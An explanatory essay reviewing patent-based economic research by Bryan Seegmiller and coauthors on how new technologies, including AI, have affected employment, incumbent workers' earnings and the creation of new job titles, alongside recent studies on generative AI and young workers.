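# What Bryan Seegmiller's patent-based research implies for forecasts of AI's effects on jobs

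## How patents are used to measure which jobs a technology affects

Bryan Seegmiller, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, studies how new technology affects employment and pay. He and several groups of co-authors have compared the text of patents with descriptions of work to see which occupations each wave of invention affected and what happened to those occupations afterwards. Many forecasts of AI's effects on jobs begin with an estimate of which tasks AI can do. The patent research adds a record of what happened after earlier technologies affected workers' tasks.

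Seegmiller wrote all the relevant papers with coauthors. *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), a Brookings paper written with Huben Liu and Dimitris Papanikolaou of Kellogg and Lawrence Schmidt of MIT, covers the longest period, from 1850 to 2020. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) follows the earnings of individual American workers. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) traces job titles that entered the census lists between 1940 and 2018. Seegmiller's entry in RePEc, a public index of economics papers, also includes *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), written with Menaka Hampole, Papanikolaou and Schmidt, and *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), written with David Autor, Caroline Chin and Anna Salomons.

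### From patent text to technology exposure

Liu and colleagues use patents because the records go back to the mid-nineteenth century in a fairly consistent form, although inventors do not patent everything. They gathered about twelve million US patents issued between 1836 and 2024. The quality of the digitized text varies widely from year to year, so they had a language model write a short summary of each patent, describing what the invention does, what is new about it, and how it could be used in production at the time.

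The comparison also needs a description of what workers did. The US government published no detailed description until the first *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1939. The researchers therefore asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that can search the web to list the daily tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. This produced 84,393 entries, or about fourteen tasks per occupation in each decade.

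An embedding model then converts every patent summary and every task into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The researchers compare two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is higher the more closely the vectors point in the same direction. Most patents have nothing to do with most tasks, so a task counts as exposed to a patent only if their similarity is above the 95th percentile of patent–task pairs, with a separate cutoff for each decade's tasks. Moving the cutoff to the 90th or 99th percentile hardly changes the results.

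The technology exposure of a task is the share of all patents issued over the next ten or twenty years that clear this cutoff. Two numbers then summarize an occupation. Its mean exposure is the average over its tasks, and its exposure concentration is the variance:

Mean exposure = (1/J) Σ Exposure(j)

Exposure concentration = (1/J) Σ (Exposure(j) − Mean exposure)²

where J is the number of tasks and the sums run over all of them.

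Roughly one pair in twenty clears the percentile cutoff in any period, whether invention was rapid or slow. Exposure therefore measures the direction of invention (which tasks the new patents most resemble) but not its intensity, as the authors point out. It cannot show whether AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did.

Many of the matches look right. An 1883 sewing machine patent is closest to sewing machine operators. Tailors have lower average exposure to it, concentrated in a few of their tasks. The method also matches a washing machine patent to laundresses and automatic telephone exchanges to telephone operators. Other matches show the limits of comparing words. The method links the spindle of a mechanical cotton picker to textile weavers, though the machine did the work of field hands. It also matches a calculating machine patent to the accountant's task of preparing financial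 statements, though the machine may well have helped accountants rather than replaced anyone.

### Separating labor-saving from labor-augmenting patents

The accountant's case illustrates a general difficulty. A patent that resembles a task may describe a labor-saving technology, which reduces the number of workers needed for the task, or a labor-augmenting one, which makes workers more productive and raises demand for what they do. Liu and colleagues use employment data to infer which effect prevailed, rather than sorting patents in advance. They find that exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with employment gains between 1910 and 1970 but with losses between 1960 and 2020. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with losses throughout.

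Kogan and colleagues had GPT-4 label each task of an occupation as routine or non-routine. They then measured how closely each group of tasks resembled breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. A breakthrough counts as labor-saving for an occupation if it is close to the occupation's routine tasks, and as labor-augmenting if it is close to the non-routine ones. They reason that capital replaces labor more easily in routine work. One patent can be both, since it may improve the equipment for several tasks at once. The measure also differs between industries and years, because firms in different industries patent relevant inventions at different times. Kogan and colleagues can therefore compare otherwise similar workers while removing trends common to a whole occupation or industry.

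Autor and colleagues instead distinguish a job's inputs from its outputs. They measure inputs with the task descriptions in the 1939 and 1977 editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and outputs with the detailed job titles in the Census Bureau's index of occupations, which lists about 30,000 in each decade. They call a patent an automation innovation, their term for labor-saving technology, if it resembles the tasks, and an augmentation innovation if it resembles the titles. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing apparatus matches the tasks of mail and paper handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matches personal appearance workers, a census category that contains the title "Technician, fingernail". A patent can be both types or neither, and occupations matched to many patents of one type tend to be matched to many of the other.

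Each procedure uses a plausible rule to infer from a patent whether the invention will replace workers, and the main evidence for the rule is how employment later changed. Kogan and colleagues find that employment fell in the jobs they had marked as exposed to labor-saving technology and rose in those exposed to labor-augmenting technology. Autor and colleagues find the same contrast with their own measures. These findings are reasonable support for the labels when applied to past technologies. Forecasters can't yet check the labels this way for a technology whose effects on employment are still to come, so they have to assume which tasks it will take over and which it will assist.

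### The employment equation

Why should the spread of exposure across tasks matter, and not only its average? The answer comes from a model that Liu and colleagues adapt from the paper with Hampole. Each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and labor and capital (machines or software) combine to perform each task. An invention lowers the price of the capital for some tasks. Writing ε for the size of that fall in each task, the change in employment N of occupation o in industry I is approximately

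Δlog N(o, I) ≈ ζη_m · m(ε) + (ζ/2β) · η_ν² · C(ε) + Δlog α_I + ζη_z · Δlog Z_I + (ζη_z/(θ − χ)) · Δlog X

Here m(ε) is the mean of the improvements across the occupation's tasks, and C(ε) is their variance. They correspond to mean exposure and exposure concentration, respectively. The parameter ζ measures how strongly the number of workers in a job responds to its pay.

The sign of the mean term depends on

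η_m = −s(ν − χ) / (ζ + νs + χ(1 − s))

where s is capital's share of costs, ν is the ease with which capital replaces labor within a task, and χ is the ease with which an industry replaces one occupation's output with another's. Cheaper capital pulls in two directions. It takes over work inside the task, the more so the larger ν is. It also makes the occupation's output cheaper, so the industry wants more of that output, the more so the larger χ is. When ν exceeds χ, replacement wins and mean exposure lowers demand for the occupation.

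Concentration always raises demand in this model. If a machine takes over some tasks, workers can shift their time to the others, and the smaller β is, the more freely they can do so. Earnings in a job are also a convex function of the pay for each of its tasks, so unequal changes in task pay raise total earnings more than equal changes with the same average.

The remaining terms are productivity spillovers. An industry that introduces new products gains weight in the economy (α_I) and employs more people in all its occupations. An industry that becomes more productive (Z_I) charges less and sells more, but this raises employment only if θ, the ease with which buyers switch between industries, exceeds χ. The last term, in X, captures economy-wide effects.

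A small example shows the difference between the mean and the concentration of exposure. It compares two jobs, each with four equally important tasks, and treats each task's exposure as its price fall ε. The last column uses the parameter values that Liu and colleagues chose for their AI simulation and leaves out spillovers.

| Exposure of the four tasks | Mean exposure | Exposure concentration | Implied change in employment |
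|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | about −9% |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | about −6% |

A ranking of occupations by average exposure would place these jobs equally. But employment falls about a third less in the job with two unaffected tasks, because its workers can shift their effort to those tasks.

### Estimates for 1850 to 2020

To test the model, Liu and colleagues regress employment growth on the two exposure measures, using 3,212 observations, each covering one occupation in one decade. An increase of one standard deviation in mean exposure is associated with 11 to 13 percentage points less employment growth over ten years and roughly 21 to 24 points less over twenty. At the same mean exposure, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure concentration is associated with 6 to 7 points more growth over ten years and roughly 8 to 13 points more over twenty.

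The estimate of 11 to 13 points applies to an occupation that becomes more exposed on average without its exposure becoming more concentrated. That is unusual, because occupations with high mean exposure usually have high concentration too. Without concentration in the model, one standard deviation of mean exposure goes with only 6 to 7 points less growth, which is probably the better guide to what happened to a typical exposed occupation. Part of the effect also reflects the long decline of manual work. With controls for how manual and how cognitive each occupation's tasks were at the outset, the ten-year estimates fall by nearly half, to about 7 points for mean exposure and under 4 for concentration.

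The census also recorded industries from 1910 on, which makes it possible to estimate spillovers. One standard deviation faster growth in the patents relevant to an industry is associated with 8 to 10 percentage points more employment growth over a decade across its occupations. Christina Patterson, in a comment that Brookings published with the paper, doubted that this isolates the spillover in the model. In early telephony, long-distance repeaters and better cables enlarged the market while automatic exchanges replaced operators, and the industry's patent count includes all three. The estimate is good evidence that inventive industries hire more, but weaker evidence that labor-saving technology by itself creates the offsetting demand.

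Over ten years, the regressions on exposure explain about 2 to 5 percent of the differences in employment growth between occupations in the same decade (the within R-squared), and the upper figure includes the contribution of past employment growth as a control. The standard deviation of an occupation's growth over a decade is about 75 percentage points, so a shift of 13 points is small by comparison. If growth rates followed a bell curve, then of two occupations one standard deviation apart in mean exposure, the more exposed one would still grow faster about 45 percent of the time. The estimates are therefore a poor basis for predicting employment in a single occupation, such as paralegals or radiographers. They are more useful for broad groups of occupations, where the other influences partly average out. From 1910 to 2020, the technology measures account for about a third of the gap in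 growth between the most and the least educated fifths of occupations.

The result may also arise because inventors aim at occupations where labor is already scarce. To address this, the paper uses a shift-share instrument, which predicts patenting in each technology class from breakthroughs five to twenty years earlier in other classes. For instance, advances in information storage preceded advances in computing. The paper combines these predictions with the share of each class's recent patents that resembled a given task. This method assumes that the earlier breakthroughs were unrelated to the labor market of the occupations later exposed. The estimates barely change (from 13.2 to 13.5 points for mean exposure in the simplest version), which makes it less likely that targeted invention explains the result.

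### The missing intercept

None of these figures measures technology's effect on the total number of jobs. Every regression includes a separate constant for each census year, which absorbs whatever moved employment in all occupations together, including population growth, recessions, and any economy-wide effect of technology (the last term of the equation). The estimated coefficients would be the same whether new technology had removed or added a tenth of the jobs in every occupation in a given decade. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

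The coefficients measure relative labor demand, the demand for one occupation compared with others, so they support neither a forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment nor a forecast that it will not. At the Brookings discussion, Adrien Auclert suggested filling this gap with assumptions about labor supply, and David Romer proposed starting with flat supply curves. Papanikolaou replied that the model could be extended in this way but that it would be hard to constrain the assumptions. The results would then depend heavily on the modeler's choices.

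### Task lists written by a language model

The early task lists are probably the least reliable part of the method. William Kerr, the other Brookings commentator, worried that a language model may use present-day information to describe the past and so create circular links. For example, the sources GPT-4o gave for its list of firefighters' tasks in 1940 included a Dayton city report from that year, but also Wikipedia and a current job advertisement site.

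Liu and colleagues checked the lists where they could, by comparing the model's tasks for 1940, 1980 and 2010 with official descriptions from about the same dates. The tasks were much closer to the description of the right occupation than to that of a randomly chosen one. The 2010 lists were so close to O*NET, the government's current database of occupations, that Liu and colleagues suspect the model had used it. This weakens the test, since a model that copies an official source will match it and may still do badly where there is nothing to copy. Katharine Abraham proposed telling the model to ignore the official sources for recent decades and seeing whether its lists held up. Papanikolaou answered that the model did not always follow instructions, and that it was hard to know which sources it had used. Kerr's suggestion of having people grade the historical lists would avoid that problem.

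Generating the task lists with a different language model provides a further check. For 1850 to 1920, with the original lists, a one standard deviation increase in mean exposure goes with about 9 points less growth over ten years. Lists from GPT-4o without web search give 6.6 points less, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and lists from Meta's Llama give a slightly positive estimate. The task lists may not be the only problem with this period, since census occupation codes were inconsistent and immigration and railways were also changing the labor market. Most of the later analysis covers only the years from 1910, but some doubt remains because the lists for 1910, 1920 and 1930 have no official counterpart either. For 1960 to 2020, the most recent period, the choice of model makes little difference, and the three sets of lists give between 13.8 and 15.0 points less growth.

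## What new technology has cost workers already in exposed jobs

Employment totals for an occupation do not show what happened to the people who left it. If employment of order clerks falls by a tenth, those who left may have retired, found better work or lost most of their income, and the census totals would be the same in each case. Kogan and colleagues can distinguish these cases because they linked Social Security earnings records for 1978 to 2016 to the Current Population Survey, a government household survey in which people report their occupation. They can identify a worker's job before a technology arrives and then follow that person's pay, even through a change of employer, industry or occupation.

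They study people aged 25 to 55 with a steady record of work, and compare each person's average earnings over the next five years with their average over the previous three. They then ask whether people with high technology exposure did worse than others of the same age and pay history who worked either in another occupation in the same industry or in the same occupation in another industry.

In the November 2025 revision of the paper, workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labor-saving technology earned about 2.1 percent less over five years than similar workers at the median. That is about $1,000 a year for someone earning the sample's median pay of $50,000. The same difference in exposure to labor-augmenting technology was associated with a loss of about 1.3 percent. The gap between the median and the 90th percentile is large, roughly 1.8 standard deviations of overall exposure,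 so the labor-saving loss is only a little over 1 percent per standard deviation. The losses are slightly larger over ten years (2.4 and 1.7 percent), so they do not look temporary.

Kogan and colleagues find little sign that inventors targeted overpaid workers whose earnings were about to fall anyway, since past earnings growth does not predict later exposure. Using a shift-share instrument like the one in the Brookings paper, they estimate an average loss of 2.3 percent from labor-saving technology and 1.2 percent from labor-augmenting technology. The labor-saving loss is better established, because the labor-augmenting estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

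### Who loses from each kind of technology

The two kinds of technology hurt different workers. The table shows the percentage change in five-year earnings for the same rise in exposure, from the median to the 90th percentile. Relative pay is a worker's pay compared with that of others in the same occupation and industry.

| Group of incumbent workers | Labor-saving | Labor-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
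| Aged 25–35 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Aged 35–45 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Aged 45–55 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Lowest quarter of relative pay | −2.1 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| 75th to 95th percentile of relative pay | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Top 5 percent of relative pay | −2.6 | −4.6 |

Labor-saving technology lowered earnings by similar amounts at every age and pay level. It did so in manufacturing and in services, in manual and in cognitive occupations, and for people with and without a college degree. The only exceptions were occupations built around dealing with other people, which neither kind of technology affected.

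Much of the average 2.1 percent loss in earnings evidently fell on a small number of workers who lost most of their pay. Kogan and colleagues count a worker as having lost a job if the worker left the employer within five years and had earnings growth in the bottom fifth. About 18 percent of the sample met both conditions. The rise in labor-saving exposure adds 1.1 percentage points to that figure, or about one extra worker in ninety. Earnings in this group fell by an average of 0.94 log points, or about 60 percent. Multiplying 1.1 percentage points by 0.94 gives 1.03 percent, about half of the average loss. The measure also includes workers who left for reasons other than a layoff and fared badly, so the share due to layoffs alone may be lower.

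### Why augmentation can hurt incumbents

Labor-augmenting technology raised demand for the work. Over ten years, the same rise in exposure was associated with 8 percent more employment in an occupation within an industry and a 9 percent larger total wage bill. Yet workers already in those jobs had lower earnings, especially older and better-paid workers, and mostly in white-collar work. Among the top 5 percent by relative pay, the chance of job loss rose by 3.8 percentage points, which accounts for about three-quarters of their lower earnings. The chance of going three straight years without wage income also rose by 0.8 points, compared with a base rate of about 3 percent for the whole sample.

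Kogan and colleagues attribute this to vintage-specific skills. An architect who has spent twenty years estimating costs by hand gets little from that experience once software does the estimates, and a newcomer who knows the software may be worth more to the firm. In their model, an improvement in the tools for a non-routine task gives each incumbent some chance of drawing a new skill level at random from the range found in the occupation. This adds the following term to the change in a worker's log earnings:

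−[b + ω(h − h̄)] · ξ

Here ξ is exposure to labor-augmenting technology, b is the skill that every incumbent loses, ω governs the chance of a new draw, h is the log of the worker's skill with the old technology, and h̄ is the average of h in the occupation. An expert has a high h, so a random draw will probably leave the expert worse off, while a weak performer may gain. This term was built to fit the pattern in the table, so the fit is not independent evidence for it. The general tendency of very high pay to fall back toward the average is an unlikely explanation for the pattern, because the comparison is with equally well-paid workers in less exposed jobs, and labor-saving technology produces no such concentration of losses at the top. The top group's loss also stays between 3.6 and 5.0 percent under six other ways of ranking workers by pay.

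Workers who entered exposed jobs did better than those already in them. Measured against what similar incumbents had earned before, entrants to jobs with high labor-augmenting exposure earned about 4 percent more than entrants to jobs with median exposure. This estimate is less reliable than the ones for incumbents because it rests on 57,500 observations rather than 1.2 million, and because people choose which jobs to enter. Some of the gain may therefore reflect differences in who entered rather than the effect of the technology.

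### How average pay can hide every loss

An occupation's average pay can change because individual workers earn more or less, or because different people work in it. In an invented example, an occupation starts with 100 workers, half earning $60,000 and half earning $40,000.

| | Before | After a labor-augmenting technology | After a labor-saving technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-paid incumbents | 50 at $60,000 | 50 at $56,000 | 50 at $56,000 |
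| Lower-paid incumbents | 50 at $40,000 | 50 at $38,000 | 25 at $38,000, and 25 earning $30,000 in other occupations |
| Entrants | none | 50 at $56,000 | none |
| Employment in the occupation | 100 | 150 | 75 |
| Average pay in the occupation | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

All 100 incumbents are worse off in both cases, but average pay does not change, because well-paid workers enter in the first case and lower-paid workers leave in the second. In the real data, too, labor-saving technology raised job loss most among workers paid less than their peers.

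Actual average pay changed much as it did in the invented example. Labor-augmenting technology had no clear effect on average pay in exposed jobs. Kogan and colleagues calculate that labor-saving technology lowered average pay by only about 0.4 percent over five years, roughly a fifth of the loss they find when they follow individual workers.

A forecast that covers only an occupation's employment or average wages can therefore be correct and still miss the losses of workers already in the job. This matters most for forecasts that AI will augment a job, which are claims about demand for the work. Historically, demand for augmented work rose while the older and better-paid workers doing it lost earnings. The best-paid 5 percent lost more from augmenting technology than from labor-saving technology.

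### Gains for others in the same industry

These losses are relative to other workers in the same industry, so they omit any benefit that the whole industry shared. To estimate that benefit, Kogan and colleagues compare workers in the same occupation but different detailed industries within one broad sector. An industry with one standard deviation more technology exposure had about 6 percent more productivity growth over five years, and its workers earned about 2.5 percent more after adjusting for their own direct exposure. Both kinds of technology contributed to the productivity gain.

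A bookkeeper at a manufacturer might thus end up better off if the company's inventions concern the assembly line. For the assemblers, the spillover could offset much of the direct loss. But subtracting one estimate from the other would not give a reliable net effect, because the two use different units of exposure and come from different comparisons.

### How far workers escape by moving

The earnings records follow people into their next jobs, so the losses above already account for anything workers regained by moving. The ten-year figures suggest that moving did not eliminate the losses on average, though it may well have reduced them.

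Losses in Sweden were of a similar order of magnitude. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), Per-Anders Edin and colleagues followed workers from 1986 to 2013. Those who began in occupations that later declined earned 2 to 5 percent less over their careers than similar workers, and those who started at the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost as much as 8 to 11 percent. The study is only a loose guide to what American workers would face, because occupations decline for many reasons besides technology and Sweden offers more retraining than the United States. Still, it suggests that most people in a shrinking occupation find other work with a modest loss of earnings.

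Workers fared worse when one technology eliminated nearly all of a job. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American telephone operators, whom AT&T replaced city by city with mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940. A decade after a city's changeover, its former operators were more likely to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid occupations. Young women who came of age later in the same cities were about as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been, because clerical and service work grew and they could take those jobs instead of becoming operators.

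### Older and younger workers in the census record

Liu and colleagues look for the same pattern across many occupations. Because a census does not follow individuals, they track cohorts. For example, they might compare the number of machinists aged 26 to 45 in 1960 with the number aged 36 to 55 in 1970. For entrants, they compare the number of people aged 16 to 25 in an occupation with the number that age ten or twenty years later. Nearly everyone in the later group started work in between. The table shows the change in employment growth, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure.

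| Group, by age at the start | Ten years | Ten years, at equal exposure concentration | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | −9.1 | −15.3 | −18.4 |
| 16–25 | −2.4 (not significant) | −14.6 | −8.8 |
| 26–45 | −6.7 | −12.4 | −15.4 |
| 46–65 | −11.4 | −17.3 | −34.7 |

Among people already in the occupation, the decline grows with age. The authors conclude that the burden falls heavily on incumbents, especially older ones, because their skills are tied to a particular generation of technology. In the middle column, however, the ten-year differences between age groups at equal exposure concentration are too small to distinguish from chance. The youngest incumbents differ in that concentration helps them about twice as much as it helps the others, presumably because they switch more easily to tasks that machines don't do.

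The figures for the oldest group also need caution. Its members are 56 to 75 after ten years and 66 to 85 after twenty, so most would have left work by then anyway. The regressions control for the average retirement rate in each cohort and year. But if people in physically demanding jobs retire early, and those jobs were also more exposed, some ordinary retirement will look like displacement.

The number of entrants also fell, by more than the number of workers aged 26 to 45. Firms hired fewer young people and young people chose other work, as happened in telephone operation, but the drop in entrants accounted for only part of the decline.

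### Young workers since the arrival of generative AI

The best-known evidence on generative AI seems to show the opposite pattern, with young workers harmed and older workers unaffected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The first version, from August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The August 2026 revision puts the shortfall at 19 percent. Part of that increase comes from a change of method. The 13 percent came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm, while the 19 percent comes from a simple comparison, which would have given 15 percent for July 2025.

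Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

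The decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations came through reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left those occupations fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, finds the same pattern in US Census Bureau data drawn from employers' records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI* (2026), report that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

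It is much less certain how much of this decline AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap for young workers, from 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may remove the effect of something other than AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The exposed occupations had also boomed in 2020 and were already falling back before ChatGPT. They have since fallen about 17 points below their pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal would not explain.

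The gap is smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, and the 2-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The original 13 percent came from estimates that adjust for firm-level shocks, and those estimates have become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up.

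Other studies raise doubts about AI as the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarizes two of them. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in payroll data. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. That is compatible with a hiring decline in exposed occupations if graduates took other jobs, but it is evidence against the idea that AI had already left large numbers of them unemployed.

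There is strong evidence that hiring of young people has fallen in exposed occupations. A national effect of 19 percent is doubtful, and it is not known how much of the true figure is due to AI.

### Whether the age patterns conflict

The studies mostly measure different things. Kogan and colleagues estimate how pay changed for people who already had steady jobs at 25 or older, so their sample leaves out nearly everyone in the payroll study's youngest group. The payroll study counts how many people of a given age hold a job, and that number can fall without anyone being dismissed. The closest historical comparison is the entrants' row in the census results, which also shows a marked fall.

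The payroll result that looks best for older workers is that employment of those over 40 has grown slightly faster where people use AI mainly to complement their own work. Workers already in those jobs could still have lost earnings, because employment also grew in the jobs that earlier labor-augmenting technology affected, while incumbents' earnings fell. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay has grown a little more slowly in the more exposed jobs, and not only for young workers.

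In the census record, employment of the oldest incumbents fell the most, and labor-saving technology raised job loss at every age, but nothing similar has appeared among older workers in AI-exposed occupations. This may be because the payroll data cover three and a half years, while the census comparisons cover ten or twenty, and firms can stop hiring sooner than they can reorganize experienced staff. It's also possible that AI replaces what beginners know and makes experience more valuable, in which case the historical pattern would be a poor guide. Payroll headcounts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because someone who leaves a sampled firm for worse-paid work elsewhere usually drops out of the count.

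## How quickly new kinds of work appear, and who gets them

New technology also creates new kinds of work, which could make up for some of the jobs that AI takes over. In a discussion of the Brookings paper by Liu and colleagues, the economist Tatyana Deryugina pointed out that software engineering could not exist without earlier inventions, and asked whether the exposure estimates miss such occupations. In two papers with Autor, Chin and Salomons, Seegmiller measures how much new work has appeared in the United States, who does it and what it pays. The papers contain much less about how long people who lose old work must wait for new work, which matters a great deal if AI spreads quickly.

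### Finding new titles in the census indexes

Census respondents describe their jobs in their own words, and Census Bureau staff use an index of job titles to sort the answers into occupations. When staff repeatedly see a title that matches nothing in the index, they tell their managers, who add it if it is distinct and common enough. In their 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues found these additions by comparing successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018. They matched similar titles by computer, then removed rewordings of existing titles by hand. For example, they did not count "Software applications developer" as new, because the index already had "Software developer".

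A title often enters the index long after people start doing the work. The Wright brothers called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer" didn't appear in the index until 1950. Many additions are specialties within an existing trade, such as solar electrician, or small activities that have grown, such as nail care.

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 held jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. The researchers assume that an occupation's workers are spread evenly over its titles, so if 10 of its 200 titles are new, they count 5 percent of its workers as doing new work.

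The same team later gained access to what individual workers had written on their survey forms, so it no longer needed this assumption. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found that 18.3 percent of US workers in 2011 to 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. The older method puts the share at about a third for the same period. The 60 percent figure is therefore probably too high, though perhaps by a smaller proportion, since titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had more time to attract workers. The newer method may undercount new work, because it treats doubtful matches as existing work.

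### Which inventions lead to new work

New job titles appear mainly in occupations linked to many labor-augmenting patents, which Autor and colleagues identify by their resemblance to the occupation's job titles. An occupation with 10 percent more of these patents gains about 2 percent more new titles over a decade. Labor-saving patents, which they identify by resemblance to the occupation's tasks, make no clear difference once the comparison accounts for labor-augmenting ones.

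Changes in demand also affect how quickly new job titles appear. New titles appeared faster in occupations that gained customers as the population's age structure changed, including practical nurses, waiters and housekeepers, and more slowly in occupations exposed to Chinese imports. If AI reduces demand for an occupation's output, it may therefore slow the creation of new specialties there as well as remove existing jobs.

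The two kinds of patent have opposite effects on employment, and these effects have changed over time. The table shows the percentage change in employment over a decade associated with 10 percent more patents of each kind. The instrumented estimates use only the variation in patenting that can be predicted from earlier breakthroughs.

| Outcome and type of patent | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
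| New titles, labor-augmenting | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Employment, labor-augmenting | +0.21 | +0.08 |
| Employment, labor-saving | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| Employment, labor-augmenting, instrumented | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Employment, labor-saving, instrumented | −0.28 (not significant) | −0.51 |

Labor-saving patents have reduced demand for labor more since 1980 than before, while the boost from labor-augmenting patents has not grown and appears to have shrunk. If both kinds of patent doubled in one occupation, the instrumented estimates for 1940 to 1980 imply that its employment would be about 1.7 percent higher after a decade, relative to other occupations in the same industry. The estimates for 1980 to 2018 imply that it would be about 1.6 percent lower.

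The differences between the two periods are statistically significant in the ordinary regressions, but the instrumented estimates for the earlier period are too imprecise to establish any change. Autor and colleagues also warn that their patent measures are too new to support firm conclusions about acceleration. Still, the recent figures are probably the better guide for AI, and a forecaster who relied on the postwar decades would expect more new work than the later record supports.

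### Who does new work

Workers under 30 are the most likely to do new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least, both in 1950 and in recent surveys. Education also matters in both periods. In 2011 to 2023, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than high school graduates of similar age in the same occupation, industry and county. Autor and colleagues suggest that younger and more educated people find it easier to learn the new skills. The older workers who lost most in exposed jobs are therefore poorly placed to get this new work.

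The kind of new work open to people without a degree has also changed. In the 1940s, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40 percent of the new work done by people with less than four years of college. They now make up less than 25 percent, while the share in health and personal services, which usually pay less, has grown. Professionals and managers now make up over 40 percent of all workers doing new work.

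### What new work pays

Workers in new kinds of jobs earn about 16 percent more than other workers, mostly because these jobs are more common in well-paid occupations. Among people in the same detailed occupation, the gap is about 2.7 percent. It falls to 1.8 percent, or $900 a year for someone earning $50,000, when Autor and colleagues also control for personal characteristics, industry and county.

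The premium is larger for work that new technology made possible. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the new titles into those linked to technology, such as wind turbine erector, and others, such as conference planner. Human checkers reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with 95 percent of them. With all the controls, the premium is 3.8 percent for technology-linked work and 1.0 percent for the rest. The premium also depends on the title's age, as the next table shows. Its figures are approximate percentages and compare pay in 2011 to 2023 with pay in jobs that already existed in 1970.

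| Title introduced | All new work | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | about 0 | −1.3 |

Autor and colleagues explain this pattern by scarcity. Few people have the expertise a new job requires, so employers pay extra until more people learn it. The premium is smaller for older titles in both groups. This fits a fading premium better than the alternative, that the newest jobs are simply better ones that will go on paying more, because there is no obvious reason why the newest jobs of both kinds should be inherently better paid. It is unclear from the data whether the premium fades because more people acquire the skills or because employers stop needing them. Autor and colleagues call the premium more durable for technology-linked work, but even there it has disappeared for titles from the 1970s.

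Individual workers keep some of the advantage of doing new work. Autor and colleagues linked the 1940 and 1950 census records of about 35 percent of workers. People who had done new work in 1940 earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than similar people who had not, whether or not they still did new work. They were also more likely to be doing new work in 1950 (19 percent, compared with 7 percent of other workers), and some had moved to an even newer specialty. Controlling for what people earned in 1940 changes the pay results only moderately, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that new jobs merely attracted people who would have earned more anyway.

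### What the two papers show about timing

The 2024 paper uses breakthrough patents from two decades earlier as an instrument for later patenting. A technology class with 10 percent more breakthroughs has about 4 percent more patents of all kinds twenty years later, and Autor and colleagues use this link to isolate changes in patenting that current demand for labor did not cause. They then compare the later patents with new job titles from the same decade. They chose the twenty-year interval between the two sets of patents, and it is not an estimate of how long displaced workers wait for new work.

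The census indexes could not provide such an estimate. The Census Bureau rarely deletes job titles, so the indexes don't show when old work disappeared. They date new work only to within a decade at best, and the 1990 and 2010 editions added so few titles that the 2026 paper merges them with the editions that followed. The last edition used in either paper is from 2018, too early to include any job that generative AI has created.

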